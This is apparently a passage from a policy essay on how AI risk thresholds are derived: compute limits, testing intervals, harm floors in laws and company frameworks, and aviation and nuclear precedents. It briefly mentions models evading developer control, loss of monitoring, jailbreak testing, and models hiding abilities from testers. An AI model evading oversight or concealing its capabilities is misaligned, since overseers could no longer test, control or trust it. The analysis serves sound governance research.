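The European threshold was deliberately set to separate the two largest models from the rest. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. This is a sensible reason to watch the largest models, but it is not an estimate of the harm they might do, so the threshold is graded "anchored to a reference point".

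The American threshold was twice as high as the largest estimate in the table. The 2023 order gave no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. The intention may have been to catch the next generation of models, since a round number just above the largest existing ones would suit that purpose, but the grade based on the published record is "no reason given".

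Policy papers were already using 10^26 by the time of the order. According to Gupta and colleagues, it appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential July 2023 paper by Anderljung and others. It then appeared in a 2024 proposal by Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues, and in an unsuccessful Californian bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. In 2023 the number was larger than any known training run, but two public models had probably passed it by April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53 with the same threshold.

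Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so, as Ansari points out. In April 2026 he still gave the threshold as 10^25 and cited a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The increase would have excluded most of the models then above the threshold. It would be easy to justify if the aim is to cover only the largest models, but if the aim is to cover dangerous ones, the Commission would need evidence that models between 10^25 and 10^26 are safe.

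### A first filter

Gupta and colleagues argue that thresholds in FLOP have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality", and they call the figure in the American order arbitrary. Their main objection is that small models can outperform large ones. In a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The larger model is general-purpose, so the comparison mostly shows that specialised models can excel at one task, which may be enough for an attacker.

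They also cite rapid gains in efficiency, noting that in less than a year researchers improved accuracy on a standard image test from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the required operations by 42%. The 42% figure appears to count the operations needed to process a single image, so it doesn't directly measure savings in training. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker similarly questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete.

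Heim and Koessler reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold should be an initial filter that identifies models worth examining and excludes the far greater number that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could require some precautions immediately, but should let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary. They would leave some dangerous small models to other rules.

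Regulators use such filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. That number is also a convention, but few people would call it useless for that reason.

Heim and Koessler answer much of the criticism, but they concede that the threshold isn't derived from a model of harm. They describe compute as a "very crude proxy for risk" and leave open how high the threshold should be, because the risk at different levels of compute is so uncertain. They also accept that a low threshold may include too many models and a high one too few. If compute is only used to select models for examination, 10^25 can't be read as an estimate of where danger begins.

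A filter would still need some justification, but much less than a limit on what developers may release. Suppose, with invented figures, that examining a model costs $2 million, that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage if nobody examined it, and that an examination would prevent this damage half the time. Examining a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 2,500. If the damage were $1 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 250.

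A regulator could set the threshold where the chance of danger reaches that level, but neither lawmakers nor their critics appear to have published an estimate of how this chance rises with compute. Still, the calculation shows why a threshold that only triggers an examination can reasonably be low, since an unnecessary examination costs little compared with the damage from a missed danger. The case for a low threshold weakens as the duties it triggers grow. If crossing it cost a developer $200 million, the chance of danger would have to be a hundred times higher to justify the expense.

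### Two thresholds that move apart

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *e* each year, an ability that originally took 10^25 operations will take 10^25 / *e*^*t* after *t* years. The table uses a threefold annual reduction, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, and a sixfold reduction, which is within the range of published estimates.

| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
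|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with a 27th of the compute at the slower rate and a 216th at the faster one. At 2024 prices, a run that cost $7 million would cost about $260,000 or $32,000. Falling chip prices would reduce these figures further, to roughly $100,000 and $12,000. The savings may be smaller for some abilities, because the rates are averages across tasks and some new methods work well only in large models. Even so, if a model trained with 10^25 operations was worth examining in 2023, a model with the same abilities may now be far below the threshold.

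Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which suggests lowering the threshold every year. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise. If efficiency improves threefold and training compute grows fourfold each year, the ratio between the two thresholds grows by a factor of 12 a year. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, after three years the first would be 3.7 × 10^23 and the second 6.4 × 10^26, more than 1,700 times higher.

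The law therefore has to specify what the threshold is for before anyone can say whether it is out of date. Heim and Koessler cite efficiency gains as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it include the growing burden on smaller companies and evidence that the models it covers pose little risk. Society may also become better at resisting attacks, which could make an ability that was dangerous in 2023 less so.

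A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many by projecting total AI compute, estimating the share used to train public models, and dividing that share between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
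|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models the laws cover may differ from these forecasts. Some models will never be available in Europe or the United States, and image generators may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Companies that modify a covered model, however, may acquire duties of their own. The database behind the forecasts includes only notable models, so the median forecasts are probably too low. Still, the growth is large enough that a regulator who planned for 30 models could have to oversee several times as many.

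Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is then stable at 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered while the largest run was 4 × 10^26, and would drop out as soon as another company trained one with 10^27, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

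### Proposed international caps

Some proposed treaties would ban training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would set it at 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25, as would Aguirre.

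The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. The proposals differ in how much AI development they are meant to allow, which explains part of the gap. But the range also suggests that researchers who share a concern about catastrophe have no agreed estimate of how much compute it would take to cause one.

Negotiators could derive a compute cap from how long it has to last. Suppose they believe that a catastrophic system would take 10^28 operations with present algorithms, and they want six years of protection. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the cap has to be 729 times lower, at about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the cap has to be about 2 × 10^23. The result still depends on a guess about how much compute is dangerous, but outsiders could at least see the guess and argue about it.

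A cap also has to be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips perform about 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations in little more than a day and 10^25 in 12 days, but would need about three years to reach 10^27. Inspectors could therefore use satellites to help enforce the highest cap, but enforcing the lowest would depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards. A number chosen for this reason would be derived, but from the limits of detection rather than from harm.

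### Deriving how often to test

Anthropic has used compute multiples to decide when a model needs new tests. Its first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also set a sixfold *safety buffer*, meaning that the tests should give warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

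The reason for making the buffer larger than the interval is simple. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test, and the next test comes after its effective compute has grown fourfold. It is then four times past the alarm point, with the danger point at six times. This leaves room for another 1.5-fold increase while the testers work. In general:

growth between tests × growth during testing ≤ buffer

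At ninefold growth a year, a 1.5-fold increase in compute takes nearly ten weeks. At the 35-fold pace that Anthropic once estimated, it takes about six. Anthropic later said that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month, which fits within either period. A single training run can leave less time because compute can build up faster. If a run with a fixed number of chips reaches a checkpoint after two months, testers have one month before it has used 1.5 times as much compute, but if it reaches the checkpoint after two weeks, they have only one week.

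A developer can derive a testing interval without knowing how much harm a model would do. It needs the size of the buffer, the speed of growth and the time that tests take, and it can measure the last two. In what it has published, Anthropic explained only why its sixfold buffer should be larger than its fourfold testing interval, not why the interval was fourfold. It also suggested that more dangerous levels might call for tests after every doubling of compute.

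Setting the alarm at the right level is much harder. For its autonomy tests, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website's database. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the alarm went off if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative figure that would provide the buffer, but it published no calculation to show that a model passing half the tasks has a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. To check this, the company would need the same missing estimate of where the danger begins.

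When Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six in October 2024, it kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic judged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs.

The old buffer would also have been too small for the new schedule. The time limit existed because models improve after pre-training in ways that the compute measure didn't capture. At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, these improvements add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Combined with a fourfold increase in effective compute, they would bring the worst-case increase between tests to about 5.3 times under the old three-month schedule, just within the sixfold buffer, and 6.9 times under the new six-month schedule, which exceeds it.

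Under the May 2025 policy, if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit the increase in compute to less than fourfold until safeguards were ready. The current policy has no compute multiple for testing. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises a new analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This covers improvements that a count of operations would miss, but the company now has to judge how much more capable a model must be to require a new analysis.

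## Definitions of catastrophic harm in frameworks and laws

Compute, test scores and research speed all describe an AI model. Deriving a threshold for them has to begin with the harm that people want to avoid. Many frameworks and laws define that harm with a harm floor, the minimum amount of harm that counts.

### Casualties and dollars

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its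 developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures. An earlier version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, according to the blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, refers to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, again in a single incident.

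Some developers set a much higher minimum. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". xAI chose more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

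Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The current policy has no such number. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. The policy specifies a scale of harm only in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so this minimum is at least tens of thousands of times higher than California's.

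Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" without giving a figure for either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, uses numbers close to California's.

| Framework or law | Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
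| OpenAI, first framework | Late 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
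| New York RAISE Act, as amended | March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Meta | April 2026 | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| Anthropic, novel weapons only | July 2026 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### Reasons for the figures

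OpenAI says it set its floor so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This explains why the floor is high, but not why it is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands.

Anthropic does not adopt a statutory number because it wants its policy to focus on the worst risks and not expand to cover every legal obligation, but this does not explain why it chose COVID-19. A recent pandemic is a sensible reference point because it gives assessors a definite picture of the consequences, but using one places the figure in the grade "anchored to a reference point".

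New York's figures also have a reference point, which is California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes other changes in the same amendment that brought the two states' laws closer together, such as an identical revenue threshold for large developers.

The number of people in California's definition fell from more than 100 to more than 50 while the bill was before the legislature, according to a California State Assembly committee's analyses of two versions of the text. The $1 billion figure stayed the same. The definition in the law does not explain either number.

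If the casualty and dollar figures in a floor are meant to mark equally serious harm, they imply a dollar value per casualty. A floor of 100 people and $1 billion implies $10 million per casualty, and a floor of 50 people and the same $1 billion implies $20 million. OpenAI's floor, read as 2,000 people and $200 billion, implies $100 million. If the legislators had calculated both figures from one measure of harm, halving the casualty figure would normally have meant halving the dollar figure.

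Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticised Anthropic's first policy for this lack of justification. She asked why a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions, and who has the authority to decide. She also warned that a company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its system counts as less risky and escapes stricter rules. She proposed that international working groups, including ethicists and economists, justify the figures and decide how often to review them.

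Anthropic has since removed the number Kasirzadeh criticised, so its policy no longer contains an unjustified figure for catastrophic harm in general, but outsiders also have less to check the policy against. The danger that companies will manipulate the number is probably smaller than she feared, because the minimum harm that counts as catastrophic has little direct effect on which safeguards a model needs.

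### A size without a probability

None of these definitions gives a figure for how likely the harm has to be. SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which rules out far-fetched scenarios.

Suppose one model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100 people, and another adds 1 in 10. The first adds an expected 0.01 deaths a year and the second adds 10, a thousand times as many, but the attack exceeds California's severity floor in both cases. The floor also groups together events of very different severity. If the first model instead added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill five million people, it would add an expected 500 deaths a year.

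| Added yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 million | 500 |

To calculate a trigger, a developer would need to know which of these rows is unacceptable, and a definition based on severity alone is not enough to determine that.

The "single incident" condition excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that killed five people each, 500 people would die, but no incident would meet the threshold. Kasirzadeh raised the similar problem that several models could each be safe enough alone but dangerous in combination. She also objected that Anthropic's first definition covered only devastation that a model directly caused. The state laws are broader on this point because a model only has to contribute materially to the harm.

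For some legal purposes, a definition of catastrophic harm only needs to set a minimum size of harm. The amended RAISE Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A court could apply this rule without knowing how much risk is tolerable, because it would use the minimum only to determine whether a statement is about catastrophic risk. The laws let developers decide the capability level at which their safeguards apply.

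### From harm floor to safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the steps between its definition of severe harm and its safeguards, so readers can check what effect the definition has on each step.

OpenAI first uses the floor, which defines "severe" harm, when it chooses which areas to track. An area has to meet five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capabilities, and the harm must be severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology qualifies because it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

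In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI describes the risk as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks. It does not say how frequent such attacks are now, how large an increase would be significant, or how many people each attack would kill.

OpenAI then tests the model. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, considers these thresholds along with other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment". Even if the thresholds came from a risk calculation, the panel would not have to follow them.

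Finally, the panel assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders make the decision. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but does not publish the probability of severe harm it considers low enough. The panel also considers the risk that rivals' models already create. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival.

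The harm floor therefore helps determine which areas OpenAI tracks, but no later step uses it as a quantity. If OpenAI replaced "thousands" with "tens of thousands", it might track fewer areas, but it would have no formula for calculating a new threshold in biology, a new test score or a new standard for safeguards.

### The EU Code and a second set of definitions

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to define risk tiers, and describe and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They choose the tiers themselves and submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

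OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the requirements of both the Code and SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

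The harm floor in OpenAI's new framework is at least 40 times lower in casualties and at least 200 times lower in money than the one in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI derived its thresholds from the harm floor, a change this large should have changed some of them. But Tier 2 for biology in the new framework describes the same help to novices as the High level in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical level almost word for word.

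In biology, it may be reasonable to use the same capability threshold for different definitions of catastrophic harm, because a model that enables novices to make a known weapon could help with an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 6,000. This is harder to defend for cyberattacks, since far more attacks could plausibly cost $1 billion than hundreds of billions. Counting those extra attacks raises the expected harm from any given model, so a capability threshold based on expected harm should be lower.

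The lower floor also differs slightly from the California law it is meant to satisfy. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's figure of 50 refers to fatalities. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's document may still cover such an attack, because its definition is not limited to the examples it gives.

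OpenAI answers the Code's question about risk acceptance mostly by describing its process. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, considers both when assessing the remaining risk, and adds safety margins. As an example, it cites treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion.

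These are the right inputs for a derivation, and the Preparedness Framework does not commit OpenAI to estimating probabilities in the same way. But the company does not publish the estimates or the level of risk it accepts, and it does not claim to have derived the tiers from the estimates. OpenAI says the tiers "quantify" capabilities in biology, but they contain no numbers apart from the 2021 baseline for comparison.

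### Meta's outcomes and the word "uniquely"

Meta sets its thresholds by starting from the outcomes it wants to prevent and the scenarios that could lead to them. In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, as Stelling and colleagues observe.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's threshold depend on what other companies have released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, 4% with a rival's public model and 5% with Meta's new one. Meta's model raises the chance fivefold compared with no AI, but by only a quarter compared with the rival's model. It does not uniquely enable the attack, because the group could have used the rival's model. If Meta had released first, the same model might have crossed the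 threshold.

Meta replaced this framework on 8 April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the new version, a model reaches the High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, and Meta must then reduce the risk before release. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two criteria for the Critical level, which covers a model whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release. The other criterion covers a model whose continued development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario.

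The change lowers the threshold considerably. Several of the new cyber scenarios compare the model with a world without frontier AI. On that comparison, the model in the example makes a fivefold difference, and a rival's earlier release no longer exempts it. But Meta has not said how large a contribution counts as substantial, so a model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.5% could fall on either side of the threshold.

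The new framework does contain some numbers for its tests. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not release it until harder tests are complete. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model needs only a 13% success rate on single attempts to reach 75%. The filter is cautious, since a false alarm only requires Meta to do some more testing.

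In Meta's example of when it would accept the remaining risk in biology, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests under attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on which requests they are and how much the answers would help, but Meta does not link the 40% to an estimate of either. Meta says it may demand more from a more capable model or a riskier release.

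For loss of control, the outcomes Meta lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor one in operation. These are not harms themselves, but Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. It chose them because many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, while it can test for a failure of monitoring. This is practical, but a threshold set this way can't come from a calculation of harm, because the method doesn't include an estimate of how much harm would follow.

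### An assessment against 65 criteria

In a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and divided them among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher initially scored the criteria in the first three areas from 0% to 100%, and a second scored those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

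Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. OpenAI had the highest score in that area, 28%.

| What the researchers looked for | Best result | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| A defined limit on acceptable risk | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
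| A limit that combines severity and probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | No developer met the criterion |
| Outside guidance in setting the limit | Google DeepMind, 10% | Almost all 0% |
| Reasons to believe that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the limit | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%, the other nine 10% or below |

OpenAI scored 10% on the second criterion because it defines severe harm, but the researchers could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Google DeepMind scored 50% on the last criterion because it explains why particular capabilities call for particular levels of security. For example, it argues that someone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build more dangerous models. This argument uses a threat model to connect a threshold to a safeguard, but it does not produce a number.

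The scores have several limits as evidence of whether developers derived their thresholds from models of harm. The researchers read only the frameworks, so they could not credit Anthropic for the uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 that it published in system cards. They checked whether a framework describes a process but did not judge its quality. They chose the weights using their own judgement, so the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is meaningless. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Meta's older framework, both of which have since changed. The finding that no developer had combined severity with probability is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check it against the texts.

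Nuclear power and aviation have long operating records that frontier AI lacks, so a developer could fairly object to using them as the standard. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark". They deliberately chose a demanding standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI may need more planning in advance than those industries did. Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but an AI accident could be irreversible or global, and models may learn to hide their abilities from testers.

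This answer justifies asking for plans, but it does not show that developers can estimate probabilities well. Companies could reach 51% by copying one another, but this does not help much, because most of the room for improvement is in governance and safeguards. No company has a good risk analysis practice for the others to copy, and the researchers suggest that the necessary methods may still be in development.

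However, the objection does not excuse companies from stating a limit. A company can say what probability of catastrophe it would accept without having the operating records needed to estimate the actual probability. For instance, it could announce that it will not release a model that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills thousands of people. It might be unable to prove that a model meets this limit, but outsiders could ask whether the company's thresholds were consistent with it.

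## Working down from a tolerated level of risk

A developer that published such a limit could calculate its other thresholds from it. It would estimate how capable a model could become before exceeding the risk the developer is prepared to accept, and set the capability threshold at that level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fullest account of this approach, which comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

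### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk threshold could, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

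The company derives the capability threshold from the risk threshold by using a risk model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. No company can map every route to harm from a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. They found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. Paying too little attention to likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the capability have no access to the model.

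Starting from a tolerated level of risk lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. If it caps expected deaths at the same number for biology and cyberattacks, its two capability thresholds will be equally strict. If it sets the thresholds separately by intuition, it may tolerate ten times as much risk in one area as in the other without noticing. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it.

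Koessler and colleagues would still base decisions on capability thresholds because, as the Frontier Model Forum also argues, companies can test a capability more reliably than they can estimate a risk. One obstacle to better estimates is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Estimating risk has remained difficult since 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including estimating likelihood and severity and deciding how much risk to accept.

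For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, and keep it anyway because the capability has large benefits or because it distrusts the estimate. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it also makes it easy for a company to avoid tightening a threshold. Outsiders could only tell whether the company had a good reason if it published both the estimate and its explanation for overriding it.

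They recommend that a limit on the risk AI adds be absolute, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An uplift multiplier does not meet this standard unless the developer also states the risk it multiplies.

### Aviation's one in a billion

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly set tolerated risks by looking at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copying limits from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Two well-known limits show how far calculation can determine a tolerated risk and how much is left to judgement.

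Aviation regulators require that any failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely have a probability of no more than about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. A failure condition is the effect that one or more faults have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. The European regulator, EASA, derives the figure in its guidance on large aircraft:

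| Step | Probability per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | 10^-6 | Accident records |
| Serious accidents from failures of the aircraft's systems, about a tenth of these | 10^-7 | Accident records |
| Limit for all system failures on a new design | 10^-7 | A judgement that new aircraft should be no worse |
| Limit for each failure condition | 10^-9 | An assumption that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions |

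The first two rows are facts about the past. The third is a choice, since regulators could have asked new aircraft to be ten times safer than old ones, which would have led to a limit of 10^-10. The fourth depends on a figure of 100 that EASA describes as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just within its limit, the total would be 10^-6, ten times the target. Regulators divided the total anyway because engineers working on one system can check their own share, whereas nobody could check the total until every system had been analysed together.

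*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the limit of one in a billion flight hours into one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 conditions at the limit would average one catastrophic event in about 1,140 years.

Engineers then work down further, to parts they can test. If an aircraft has three independent control systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A test of a few thousand hours can show roughly how often one system fails, so nobody has to observe a billion hours of flight. The calculation is wrong if the systems aren't independent, for example because a single fire could disable all three. A capability threshold would serve the same purpose for AI as the component's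 failure rate does here. A developer could measure it, and a calculation would connect it to a harm that nobody wants to observe.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, after trying out a 1983 version. It began with the principle that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. It then interpreted "no significant additional risk" as no more than 0.1% of the risk they already face from other causes.

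Each limit was a thousandth of the risk Americans already faced. Their chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for prompt deaths from reactor accidents came to 5 in 10 million. Their chance of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit for cancer deaths came to 2 in a million.

An engineer can't test a reactor against a neighbour's chance of death, so the NRC also uses limits on events inside the plant. One is a frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release of radioactive material, meaning a release before people nearby have had time to leave. This keeps the risk of prompt death within 5 in 10 million as long as a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is no more than 5%:

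1/100,000 × 5% = 5 in 10 million

The choice of 0.1% is the main judgement in this derivation. The reasoning is that a risk is insignificant if it is very small compared with the others people live with, but the same reasoning could support 1% or 0.01%. The area over which the NRC averages the risk is also a judgement. The 1983 version counted cancer deaths among people within 50 miles of a plant, and the 1986 version reduced this to 10 miles. The larger area includes many people who live too far away to be in much danger, so it lowers the average and makes the goal easier to meet.

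Koessler and colleagues see the nuclear goals as the closest precedent for their proposal. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether to impose new requirements on plants in general, and the plants then follow those requirements. Similarly, an AI developer could use a risk threshold to set its capability thresholds, then use those to make daily decisions.

### The one-in-a-million limit

Many regulators cap the risk to a single person at one in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues think the regulators may simply have copied each other.

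American food regulators arrived at the same number in a different way. In 1961 the statisticians Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan suggested treating a substance as virtually safe if it caused cancer in no more than one person in 100 million. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in food, but in 1977 it settled on one in a million, a hundred times less strict, as a risk too small to matter. Neither figure came from a calculation of how much cancer society should accept.

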